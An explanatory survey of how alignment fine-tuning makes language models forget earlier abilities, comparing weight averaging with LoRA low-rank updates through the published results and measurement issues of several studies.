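# Weight averaging and low-rank updates as remedies for forgetting in alignment fine-tuning

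## Forgetting in alignment fine-tuning, and the two remedies

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge and skill. They then train it to follow instructions and answer in ways people prefer. This second stage, called alignment fine-tuning, often makes the model worse at things it could do before. Two remedies that need little computation act directly on the model's weights, the numbers it uses to produce text. Weight averaging combines the weights of the fine-tuned model with those of an earlier version, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation) restricts in advance the kind of change fine-tuning can make to the weights. Researchers disagree about how well either works, and about whether they do anything more than keep the weights close to their values before fine-tuning.

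### From base model to assistant

The models in this literature have between 20 million and 80 billion weights, which are numbers mostly arranged in large matrices. A model converts text into lists of numbers, passes them through the matrices, and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to lower a loss, which measures how bad the model's outputs are.

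Pretraining produces a base model, using a loss that measures how poorly the model predicts the next token of ordinary text, mostly from the web. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how a base model continues the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, gives George W. Bush and then continues with Florida's governor, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has also had alignment fine-tuning, gives the name and the dates of the two terms, then stops.

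Supervised instruction tuning is the simplest way to turn a pretrained model into an aligned one. It keeps the next-token loss but trains on instructions paired with good answers, and usually computes the loss only on the answers.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of whole answers and mark the better one, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements as a score. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model's output probabilities, so RLHF already limits how much the model changes, but the penalty doesn't constrain the weights directly.

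Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a reward model. It trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model.

These steps come in sequence, and the sequences have grown. OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe of 2022 used roughly 10,000 instruction examples, then about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for RLHF. Tülu 3 used about a million instruction examples and a million preference pairs, followed by a short run of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Lambert describes the leading models of 2026 as going through many rounds, so there is no single earlier version of such a model against which to measure forgetting.

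### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the loss in a model's other abilities caused by alignment fine-tuning. Early evidence suggested this tax was small. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found that modest interventions, such as prompting a model to behave as an assistant, did not compromise the performance of large models. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) found losses under heavier training in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, where they trained OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with three billion weights. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common-sense question answering improved for a time and then declined too.

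Alignment fine-tuning can also damage a model's calibration, the agreement between its confidence and how often it is right, even when its accuracy improves. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) measures this damage with expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, where zero is perfect. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, alignment fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma-3-12B from 42.4% to 39.8% and raised its calibration error from 0.02 to 0.53. The smaller Gemma-3-4B gained two points of accuracy, but its calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.64.

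*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) adds that aligned models write with less variety, and argues that the usual form of RLHF makes this more or less inevitable because it can only target a single peak of preferred answers. It also cites evidence that base models beat their aligned versions on reasoning benchmarks. This is hard to reconcile with *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025), which compared almost 30 combinations of model and training and found that fine-tuning a base model brought moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic, with losses concentrated in culture and factual knowledge. Prompting may explain part of the difference, since base models often need carefully built prompts to perform well. Either way, whether fine-tuning helps or harms, and by how much, depends on the ability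 tested.

### The two remedies as formulas

Both remedies are easiest to state in terms of the update, written Δ:

Δ = (fine-tuned weights) − (earlier model's weights)

The merging literature also calls this difference a task vector, as Crisostomi (2026) does in the thesis *Model Merging*. It is one long list of numbers, one per weight, and it contains everything that the fine-tuning did. Weight averaging keeps a fraction of it:

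averaged weights = (earlier model) + αΔ

The mixing coefficient α runs from 0, which gives the earlier model, to 1, which gives the fine-tuned one. At α = 0.5, every weight is halfway between its old and new values. Multiplied out, the formula is (1 − α) × (earlier model) + α × (fine-tuned model), which is why the method is called averaging. It needs no data or further training, and Hu and colleagues point out that it can run without graphics processors. Their main results use spherical interpolation, a related method that follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line, and they report similar trade-offs with both. Harmon and colleagues use α for the earlier model's share, so their α of 0.1 is an α of 0.9 in the formula above.

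LoRA steps in before training starts. Take one weight matrix W from the earlier model. Full fine-tuning would adjust every entry of W. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds on:

new matrix = W + γAB

Here γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W is a 4096-by-4096 matrix, it holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A has 4096 rows and 16 columns, and B has 16 rows and 4096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or one in 128. The product AB is still a 4096-by-4096 matrix and can change every entry of W. But B reduces an input of 4096 numbers to 16 before A maps it back to 4096, so the change that fine-tuning makes to W has rank at most 16. B usually starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the earlier model.

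People first used LoRA because it reduces the memory needed for fine-tuning. Later work, especially *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024), suggested that it might also protect abilities the model already had.

Averaging shortens Δ without changing its direction, while LoRA limits the directions available to Δ in each matrix but not its length. A LoRA run with a high learning rate can therefore, in principle, move far from the earlier model. A developer can use both methods, since scaling AB by α averages a LoRA model with its starting point.

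### Which earlier model?

The "earlier model" in both formulas differs between studies. Hu and colleagues use the pretrained base model as the earlier model and the officially released assistant as the fine-tuned one, so their Δ covers the developer's entire alignment pipeline. Lin and colleagues start from a model already instruction-tuned on chat conversations, so their Δ covers only the later RLHF. This difference is easy to miss. Hu and colleagues describe Lin and colleagues' work as averaging "pretrained and RLHF-tuned models". Biderman and colleagues start from a base model, Llama-2-7B, but mostly train it on code and mathematics, which is closer to specialisation than to alignment in general.

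In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) studied another case, in which a company adapts a finished assistant to its own field. They trained seven instruction-tuned models further on legal or medical material, reasoning that few organisations build an assistant from a base model when they can adapt someone else's.

Results from one of these cases may not hold in another. Averaging with a base model moves the weights towards a model that is well calibrated but does not reliably answer questions. Averaging with an instruction-tuned model combines two assistants, but can recover little calibration if instruction tuning had already removed it. With a finished chat model, the abilities at risk include the alignment itself. Harmon and colleagues found that the starting point mattered in their own comparison. Reasoning training from base models brought large gains with mostly low forgetting.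 The same kind of training from instruction-tuned models changed little with small datasets, and with large ones it gave mixed results that no single factor explained.

### Measuring what a model has forgotten

The most common way to measure forgetting is to average some benchmark scores before and after fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues use the mean of three tests of common sense and school science. This method is easy to run and comparable across studies, but it can miss large losses in areas the benchmarks don't cover. Thede and colleagues describe an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model that, after training on legal data, scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% higher on a test of instruction following, while its robustness across languages dropped by 16.4%. They also count a 4.3% change in verbosity as forgetting, which is more debatable, and they concede that some drift of this kind is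 a trade-off that depends on the application.

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) mostly measure the pretraining loss again on held-out text after fine-tuning, instead of using benchmarks. This method detects small changes and involves no guessing. But fine-tuning is supposed to make an assistant write differently from typical web text, so some rise in this loss is presumably intended.

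An average score also doesn't show which individual answers changed. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before fine-tuning and 70 after. It may have lost 10 correct answers and gained none, or lost 25 and gained 15. Harmon and colleagues argue that these cases differ, since learning one fact does not make up for losing another. They measure forgetting as the share of all questions that go from right to wrong, and count gains separately.

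On multiple-choice tests some of those flips are luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks evenly among the k options. A guesser is wrong k − 1 times for every time it is right, so the share of lucky hits is (1 − accuracy)/(k − 1). Subtract the lucky hits from the accuracy, and what remains is the share of questions the model really knew, which is also the most it could possibly forget:

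maximum forgetting = (k × accuracy − 1)/(k − 1)

With four options and 80% accuracy, about 6.7% of the answers were lucky and the ceiling is 73.3%. To correct the raw count of flips, Harmon and colleagues multiply the lucky share before training by the error rate after it and subtract the result. If accuracy falls to 70% and no answers moved the other way, that is 6.7% × 30%, or 2%, which turns 10% raw forgetting into 8%. (The paper's own text gives "about 6%" for this example, which does not match its formula.)

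The correction for guessing looks too small for a capable model. If an unchanged model that scores 80% takes the same four-option test twice, guessing afresh each time, three quarters of its correct guesses will be wrong the second time, which is 5% of all questions. The formula gives only 1.3%, because it applies the same chance of a later error to questions the model guessed as to questions it knew. The corrected figure would therefore show "forgetting" on nearly 4% of questions even though the model had not changed, so small corrected values deserve some suspicion.

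The ceiling is the more useful part, particularly for comparing models of different sizes. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options. Hu and colleagues report that the base version of Gemma-3-1B scores 11.2%, which puts the ceiling at about 1% with k = 10. The base version of Gemma-3-27B scores 49.4%, which puts its ceiling at about 44%. The small model can show almost no forgetting on this test because its base score is barely above chance.

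These counts don't show whether a model has lost knowledge or still has it but no longer produces it in response to the usual question. When Harmon and colleagues read individual answers, they found models trained for code that would not reply with a letter when the options were numbers, or that put the answer inside a Python program. The scoring marks such replies wrong, and a user might too, but correcting a formatting habit takes a different fix from restoring a missing fact.

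### The learning–forgetting frontier

Even a perfect measure of forgetting would not show that a remedy works, because a model can avoid forgetting by learning little. Setting α to 0 prevents all forgetting, but the model also learns nothing new. Stopping early or training with a tiny learning rate has nearly the same effect. Biderman and colleagues call it trivial that models which change less will forget less, and ask instead whether LoRA can reach the same performance on the new task with less forgetting.

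Answering that requires scoring many models on both the new task and the old abilities. Watts and colleagues define the trade-off as the set of all score pairs that one starting model can reach under different fine-tuning settings. In their experiments, they trace this set by varying the learning rate over a ten-thousandfold range. The set's outer edge, called the learning–forgetting frontier, is the best retention of old abilities available at each level of success on the new task.

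Judging a remedy by a single pair of scores is misleading. Suppose full fine-tuning raises the new-task score from 20 to 50 and lowers the old-task score from 60 to 50, while a remedy ends at 40 on the new task and 56 on the old. Whether the remedy helped depends on the old-task score at the point when full fine-tuning had also reached 40 on the new task. If that score was 57, the remedy did slightly worse than stopping full fine-tuning early, whereas if it was 52, the remedy did better.

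Comparing methods by their frontiers can also mislead. A method looks worse than it is if its testers tried too few settings, and methods are rarely tested with equal effort. Averaging gives a whole curve from one finished training run, just by varying α, whereas LoRA needs another run for every new rank or learning rate. Which method looks better can also depend on the choice of axes. For example, a frontier drawn with accuracy on the old tasks doesn't measure calibration.

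There are three competing interpretations of this evidence. Advocates of averaging argue that some models between the earlier and the fine-tuned one balance old and new abilities better than other methods do, and that some occasionally outperform both. Advocates of LoRA argue that a low-rank update preserves most of the earlier model's abilities while still having enough capacity for the new behaviour. Sceptics reply that both remedies only limit how far the weights move. In their view, forgetting depends on that distance and on how steeply the pretraining loss rises along the way, so any other method that moves the weights less should work about as well.

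## The case for averaging the weights from before and after alignment

Weight averaging needs no further training, so a developer can test a few values of α and keep the best. The developer can also lower α later if users complain that the assistant translates badly or sounds overconfident.

Advocates also claim, more boldly, that averages reach a better learning–forgetting frontier than other methods. This requires scores that don't simply change in proportion to α. Suppose alignment raises a preference score from 20 to 50 and lowers a translation score from 60 to 50. If both scores changed in proportion to α, the model at α = 0.5 would score 35 and 55. A developer could get the same result without averaging by sending each question to one of the two models at random. Averaging improves on this only if the model at α = 0.5 scores higher, at, say, 45 and 58. The evidence for averaging is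 mostly curves that bend above the straight line between the two models' scores, along with some cases where the average beats both models on the same test.

The method comes from image recognition. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) worked mainly with CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web that can classify pictures without further training. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, made it better at ImageNet but could make it worse at sketches, sculptures and unusual photographs of the same kinds of object. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning raised accuracy on five collections of such images by 4 to 6 percentage points over earlier methods, and raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. Wortsman and colleagues recommended α = 0.5 for people with no better information.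 Averaging the weights of two neural networks typically gives a network no better than a random one, but accuracy stayed high along the whole straight line between the two versions of CLIP. Earlier work had observed the same for networks that share part of their training, and a language model and its aligned version share all their training up to the start of alignment.

### Averaging against its rivals

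Lin and colleagues applied weight averaging to RLHF, and their comparison still provides much of the evidence for the method. They chose OpenLLaMA-3B partly because its pretraining data is public, so they could test methods that reuse that data. The earlier model in their averages is OpenLLaMA-3B after instruction tuning on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations.

They then aligned it by rejection sampling, a simple form of RLHF. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the language model trained on those 2,048 answers. The full run had ten rounds. To measure forgetting, Lin and colleagues used four tests of common sense and school-level question answering, two of reading comprehension, and one of translation from French to English.

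Early stopping used the model from round 2, 4, 6 or 8. L1 and L2 regularisation added a training penalty proportional to the absolute or squared distance between the model's weights and their earlier values. Knowledge distillation penalised changes in the model's outputs instead of its weights. The comparison also included LoRA and a method that averages weights during training. All of these methods reduced forgetting but lost some reward. When Lin and colleagues plotted reward against each group of old abilities, the curve for averaging the weights from before and after alignment lay above those of nearly all the other methods.

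The size of the advantage depends on the ability being tested. The plotted translation scores range from about 5 to 30 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, so the choice of method mattered a great deal there. The plotted common-sense scores all lie between about 54% and 55%, so the best method leads by only a fraction of a point.

Lin and colleagues also compared averaging with the KL penalty in PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind the original ChatGPT. This penalty, usually included in PPO, discourages the model's output probabilities from drifting. They tried strengths of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Larger penalties reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging kept more reading comprehension for the same reward.

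Replay, a stronger competitor to averaging, mixes some of the original pretraining text into the alignment data to help the model retain its earlier abilities. Lin and colleagues replayed between a quarter and four times as much text as the RLHF data contained. Replay beat averaging on reading comprehension but lost on common sense and translation, even at the largest amount. They attribute the losses to the replayed text being a tiny sample of the pretraining data. The largest amount was 1.6 billion tokens (four times 400 million), or about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion used in pretraining. (The paper gives 0.01% in one place and 0.03% in another, but neither matches its own token counts.) The model gets little training on abilities that rarely appear in such a sample. Averaging doesn't need a sample, because the earlier model's weights already contain all of that model's abilities.

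This comparison was not quite even. For the methods that act during training, Lin and colleagues collected the best answers from the main run and then trained a fresh copy of the earlier model on them, with the penalty or low-rank restriction in place. Averaging used the model from the main run directly, so the methods differed in training procedure as well as in how they limited forgetting. Lin and colleagues also tested few settings, with five strengths for each weight penalty and three for distillation. LoRA's results depended heavily on where it was applied. It reached a reasonable reward only at rank 512 when applied just to the feed-forward blocks, which process tokens one at a time, but did well at rank 16 when also applied to the attention blocks, which combine information across tokens. A more thorough search would quite possibly have narrowed the gap.

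### Why an average might do better than halfway

Lin and colleagues explained their result by adapting a theory of how averaging helps classifiers on unfamiliar data. In this theory, a model relies on many features, each of which weakly indicates the right answer and is misleading with probability p. Chance differences in data and training can lead two models to rely on different features, even for the same task. The averaged model uses both sets. Since the features fail independently, a larger and more varied set is less likely to fail all at once.

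Suppose each model uses n features and the two have m of them in common. A single model's accuracy is F((1 − p)√n), where F is a function that rises with its argument. If the two tasks have the same possible answers, the averaged model's accuracy on either task is

F((1 − p) × √(2n²/(n + m)))

The average therefore performs like a single model with 2n²/(n + m) features. With n = 20, that is 40 features if the two models share none, about 27 if they share 10, and 20 if they share all of them, in which case averaging gains nothing. Averaging also gains nothing if the tasks share no possible answers, because the second model's features then carry no information about the first task.

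Lin and colleagues then apply this to a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, which processes text through a stack of layers. The lower layers, which are near the input, do work that almost any task needs, such as representing the meanings of words. For these layers, translating a sentence and answering a user politely are similar tasks. Averaging them should therefore help both the old abilities and the reward, while averaging the upper layers should help less.

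They tested this by dividing OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three groups (1–8, 9–17 and 18–26) and averaging one group at a time, leaving the other two at their aligned values. Averaging the lowest group improved both reading comprehension and reward. They found the same pattern in models aligned with DPO and PPO. The higher reward is better evidence for the method than the overall curves are, because restoring some of the old weights should lower the reward if averaging only undoes part of the alignment.

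The theory provides much weaker support. It describes a one-layer classifier with equally reliable features that don't interfere with one another, very little noise, and an equal mix of the two models. None of these assumptions closely fits a language model writing a paragraph. There are also two problems specific to alignment. First, the gain shrinks as the two models' features overlap. An aligned model starts from the earlier model and usually trains for a short time, so the overlap is presumably large and, by the formula, averaging should gain very little. Second, the theory never predicts a loss. With shared answers, the average does at least as well as each parent on that parent's own task, and with separate answers it does equally well. But in the experiments, moving the whole model back towards its earlier weights reduced forgetting and also lowered reward. The theory gives a reason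 why an average might sometimes beat both parents, but it doesn't explain this ordinary trade-off.

### A separate mixing coefficient for each part of the model

If layers respond differently to averaging, a single α for the whole model is wasteful. Lin and colleagues first checked this by hand, lowering the coefficient by 0.1 in the upper or in the middle and upper layers, and found that some uneven mixtures beat the curve for plain averaging on several benchmarks at once. They then automated the search in a method called heterogeneous model averaging:

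1. Run RLHF as usual to get the aligned model.
2. Let the aligned model answer prompts from the RLHF data, take the 5,000 answers with the highest reward, and sample about 2,000 of them.
3. Split the layers into three parts and give each part its own mixing coefficient, keeping the mean of the three fixed at a chosen α.
4. Adjust the three coefficients, without training the weights themselves, so that the averaged model gives those 2,000 answers the highest possible probability.

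The fixed mean in step 3 is the main protection against forgetting. The aligned model generated the answers, so without that constraint step 4 would tend to push all three coefficients towards 1 and return the aligned model. The method selects for higher reward among mixtures with the same mean, on the assumption that they forget about equally. That assumption becomes less reliable as the number of parts grows. With six or nine parts, the reward rose further but reading comprehension fell, and the frontier was slightly worse than with three parts, though still better than with plain averaging.

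The search uses no examples of the abilities it is supposed to protect, which Lin and colleagues regard as an advantage. They compared the search with AdaMerging, which fits a coefficient for each layer to data from a chosen task. When they fitted AdaMerging to reading comprehension, it preserved common sense poorly. Nobody can list every ability a pretrained model has, so a method that protects only the listed ones leaves most of them unprotected.

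Lin and colleagues also tested two larger, publicly released assistants, each with about seven billion weights and aligned with DPO. They measured alignment on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. With layer-wise averaging, Zephyr-7B-β's win rate rose from 8.10% to 9.32%, its reading comprehension score from 37.47 to 38.93, and its translation score from 36.55 to 37.23. Its common-sense score barely changed, from 66.34 to 66.55. Zephyr-7B-Gemma gained 0.2 points in win rate and 1.3 in reading comprehension.

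All of these numbers rose, which is encouraging, but the gains are small. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a gain of 1.22 points is about ten extra wins, which could be chance. The GPT-4 test also left out plain averaging for lack of budget, so these figures don't show how much the separate coefficients added. A cheaper automatic judge did favour the layer-wise version over plain averaging on Zephyr-7B-β.

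Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2 as a default, but it is unclear which model gets that share. Their formula gives it to the RLHF model, and the appendix likewise describes the instruction-tuned model as the starting point of the average and the RLHF model as its end point. On this reading, the earlier, instruction-tuned model gets 80% of the weight. Yet they also write that α = 0.2 reduces forgetting without hurting alignment, and their results look like those of a model close to the aligned end. Averages of Zephyr-7B-β score from about 38 to 42 in reading comprehension, and the recommended one scores 38.93, near the aligned model's 37.47. On OpenLLaMA, mixtures with base coefficients of 0.2 to 0.4 earn rewards of about 6.6 to 7.0, at the top of a scale that begins near 5. Both results fit better if 0.2 is the earlier model's share, which would be α = 0.8 in the usual formula. The appendix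 also contradicts the main text on the three coefficients, with an equation that makes their sum, rather than their mean, equal α. Testing values near both 0.2 and 0.8 would cover both readings of the recommendation.

### Averages that beat both parents

The OpenLLaMA experiments compared averaging with other remedies on one small model. Hu and colleagues tested more and newer models, and also examined whether averaging could restore calibration. Their pairs of base and instruction-tuned models came from Gemma-3, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama-3.1. They averaged each pair with α from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested the results on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. They didn't train any models, so their experiments show how useful averages of two finished models are, but not how averaging compares with early stopping, penalties or LoRA.

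The loss of calibration seen in two Gemma models appeared in every pair, though it was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, whose calibration error on MMLU-Pro rose from 0.06 to 0.19. The cause was inflated confidence. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90% after alignment, although most still answered only about a third of the questions correctly.

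Averaging reversed much of this and often improved accuracy too. The table gives the MMLU-Pro results for six of the pairs, with each accuracy followed by its calibration error.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Most accurate average | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4%, 0.02 | 39.8%, 0.53 | 44.3%, 0.22 | 0.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4%, 0.04 | 47.8%, 0.48 | 51.9%, 0.22 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7%, 0.06 | 28.1%, 0.33 | 29.4%, 0.15 | 0.8 |
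| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1%, 0.04 | 32.8%, 0.47 | 37.8%, 0.27 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6%, 0.06 | 43.1%, 0.45 | 45.8%, 0.19 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7%, 0.06 | 37.7%, 0.19 | 37.7%, 0.06 | 0.9 |

In five of the six pairs, the best average was more accurate than either of the two models averaged. In the sixth, Llama, it was as accurate as the instruction-tuned model and had a third of its calibration error.

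A fixed α of 0.5 would also have beaten both original models in the same five pairs, so the result doesn't depend on picking the best of nine averages after seeing their scores, although doing so makes the method look better than it is. For Gemma-3-27B, all nine averages beat both original models. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so gains of two points or more are unlikely to be due to chance, though the gain of about half a point on the smallest Qwen model could be. Hu and colleagues also found that the gains in the Gemma family grew with model size.

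Their results for Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA need more caution. The base model scored 31.5%, the instruction-tuned model 29.1%, and the average at α = 0.7 scored 33.0%, with a calibration error of 0.065 against 0.320 for the instruction-tuned model. The calibration gain is secure, since all nine averages had errors of 0.08 or less. The accuracy gain is not secure, because three of the nine averages scored below the base model, and the published percentages correspond to 1,192 scored items, of which the α = 0.7 average got only 18 more right than the base model. That average also scored much lower than the instruction-tuned model on following explicit instructions, at 28.8% against 73.0%.

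Averaged models beat both the original and the aligned model mostly on tests where alignment had changed accuracy little. On hard competition mathematics, alignment had raised Gemma-3-12B from 16.3% to 55.8%, and the average that did best on MMLU-Pro scored only 38.8%. Whether an average counts as an improvement therefore depends on whether its users mainly want knowledge and well-calibrated confidence or the skills that alignment added.

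Hu and colleagues also set α above 1, extending the update past the aligned model, to see whether more of it would help. This made everything worse. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 39.8% at α = 1 to 38.4% at α = 1.1 and 11.6% at α = 2, which is close to guessing among ten options. Together with the results for the averaged models, this means that accuracy on this test peaked at an α well below 1. That is what one would expect if alignment had overshot the best point for factual knowledge, though it doesn't explain why.

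In Hu and colleagues' geometric interpretation, alignment moves the weights into a narrow valley of the loss, where the model is very confident, and averaging moves them back towards the broader valley where the base model lies. Earlier work had associated broad valleys with better calibration and generalisation. Hu and colleagues admit that they have no formal theory of why the averaged model is so often more accurate than both of the models being averaged.

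A developer who only wants better calibration can use temperature scaling, a simpler method that divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. A constant above 1 makes the model less confident without changing which answer it ranks first. Hu and colleagues object that this can't improve accuracy, requires labelled examples for each task, and does nothing for the quality of open-ended writing. These objections are reasonable, but they didn't compare temperature scaling with weight averaging. For a company that already has labelled examples from its own task, temperature scaling may restore calibration without reducing the model's ability to follow instructions.

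Averaging has a clearer advantage when the goal is to restore the variety that alignment removes. On a benchmark of open-ended prompts, some averages of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B gave useful answers and a larger number of distinct ones. SimBench tests how well a model predicts the spread of a group's answers to a survey or a moral dilemma. The best average scored 20.4 on it, compared with 18.2 for the instruction-tuned model and 7.7 for the base model. The task requires both following an instruction and representing disagreement, so the average had to draw on both models.

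### Averaging during training

Averaging the weights after training can only produce a point between two finished models. If the model is instead pulled towards the earlier one throughout training, later steps can recover some of the reward lost to the pull. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) built a method on this idea in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*. They first averaged models from before and after RLHF and found, as others had, that this reduced the alignment tax but also lowered the reward.

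The online merging optimiser addresses forgetting by merging at every training step. An ordinary optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, makes only the change that would most improve the training objective. The online merging optimiser combines that change with a second direction, the update that instruction tuning made to the base model. Each step then raises the reward while staying roughly in line with that earlier update. The second direction points from the base model towards the instruction-tuned one, so the method differs from averaging back towards a base model.

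Lu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen and LLaMA models with 1.8 to 8 billion weights, using DPO and a related method called KTO, and report higher reward and a smaller alignment tax. However, the developer has to decide on the merging before training begins, so the method loses one of the main advantages of the simple average.

Averaging weights during training does not always beat a single average at the end. Stochastic moving averaging, one of the rival methods that Lin and colleagues tested, did worse. Which weights a method combines, and how strongly, seems to matter more than how often it combines them.

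### Averaging several fine-tuned models

Many reports of "model averaging" describe something else, averaging several fine-tuned models with each other. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the same earlier model twice, with different data or settings, and gets two updates, Δ₁ and Δ₂. The average of the two models is

(earlier model) + (Δ₁ + Δ₂)/2

Averaging two updates keeps in full the changes they share and halves the changes unique to one run. The purpose is usually to combine skills or even out random differences between runs. In "rewarded soups", which Lin et al. and Hu et al. both discuss as related work, each model learns from a different reward, and averaging the models balances those rewards. Neither purpose depends on preserving what the earlier model could do.

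The two practices nevertheless have overlapping effects. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ have the same length and point in unrelated directions, their average is about 0.71 times as long as either. The average of four such updates is half as long as any one of them. Unless the updates are nearly identical, averaging several fine-tuned models therefore also brings the weights closer to the earlier model, which may reduce forgetting even when that isn't the goal.

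WARP (weight averaged rewarded policies), a 2024 method from Alexandre Ramé and colleagues at Google DeepMind, averages weights at three stages. It starts several RLHF runs from one model. In each run, the KL penalty compares the model with a moving average of its own recent weights, so the reference changes as the model improves. WARP then merges the finished models, averages the result with the starting model, and starts the next round from that average. Ramé and colleagues found that repeating this gave Gemma models higher rewards for the same drift in their outputs.

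Developers of released models also use averaging, though they mostly average fine-tuned models with each other. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes averaging models from experiments with different data or settings at each stage of alignment. Cohere built Command A, released in 2025, partly by merging models that it had trained separately for different skills. These cases show that averaging is practical at scale, but they provide little evidence about whether averaging with an earlier model prevents forgetting.

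Google's 2025 report on Gemma 3 lists an improved version of WARP among the methods used in alignment. So the instruction-tuned Gemma models that Hu and colleagues averaged with their base models had probably been through some averaging already. Moving them further back towards the base model still raised their accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

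## The case for low-rank updates

Advocates of LoRA want to limit forgetting during fine-tuning, rather than partly reverse it afterward by averaging weights. They argue that the product AB, which LoRA adds to a weight matrix W, has too low a rank to disturb most of what W does.

Part of this argument is linear algebra. At rank 16, B reduces an input of 4,096 numbers to 16. If those 16 numbers are all zero, AB adds nothing, and the new matrix gives the same output as W. These inputs form a space of at least 4,080 dimensions out of 4,096. Full fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this for any input. So if a model's old abilities mostly depend on directions that the new task doesn't need, LoRA can teach the task without changing them, and the developer doesn't have to give up reward to recover lost translation skill.

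That condition is unlikely to hold, because real inputs mix many directions and most have some component along B's 16 directions. Training fits those directions to the new task, without regard to old tasks. The algebra shows only that LoRA could protect old abilities.

### Code and mathematics

Much of the later debate stems from experiments by Biderman and colleagues, who trained the base model Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics in two ways. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of Python files or mathematical web pages. Instruction tuning used question-answer pairs, about 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics, for up to 16 epochs (passes through the data). In each case they compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, applied to all the matrices in every layer, and tuned the learning rate for each method.

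"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" measures learning with HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Its retention score is the average of three tests of common sense and school science.

After 20 billion tokens of code, full fine-tuning scored 0.263 on HumanEval and 0.545 on retention. LoRA scored 0.224 and 0.617 at rank 256, 0.196 and 0.626 at rank 64, and 0.162 and 0.635 at rank 16. Retention rose at each step as the HumanEval score fell, so a developer can choose the rank to balance learning against retention.

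The table compares the methods' frontiers by pairing runs that nearly match on one of two scores. It lists the HumanEval or GSM8K score first and the retention score second.

| Training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 0.218, 0.599 (4 billion tokens) | 0.224, 0.617 (20 billion tokens) |
| Code, instruction tuning | 0.497, 0.446 (8 epochs) | 0.498, 0.631 (4 epochs) |
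| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 0.293, 0.618 (20 billion tokens) | 0.202, 0.616 (20 billion tokens) |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 0.641, 0.599 (2 epochs) | 0.625, 0.599 (4 epochs) |

In the first row, LoRA's lead in retention is 0.018, compared with 0.072 at the end of training. About three quarters of its apparent advantage in that experiment came from having learned less, and it needed five times as much data to reach the same HumanEval score. The second row is much better for LoRA, because both methods reached almost the same score on code but full fine-tuning forgot far more. Stopping full fine-tuning after four epochs would still have left it behind LoRA on both measures, with scores of 0.470 on HumanEval and 0.512 on retention.

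For mathematics, by contrast, full fine-tuning learned far more than LoRA from the web pages and slightly more from the questions for the same amount of forgetting. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA can offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics, and that the differences between datasets make it hard to say whether the two methods differ fundamentally.

The explanation may be that there was less forgetting to prevent in mathematics. The mathematical web pages are mostly English sentences, so they are closer to the model's original training data than Python is, and the model forgot little under any of the methods. If that is right, LoRA's benefit in alignment should depend on how much the alignment data differs from the original data, and most alignment data is ordinary prose.

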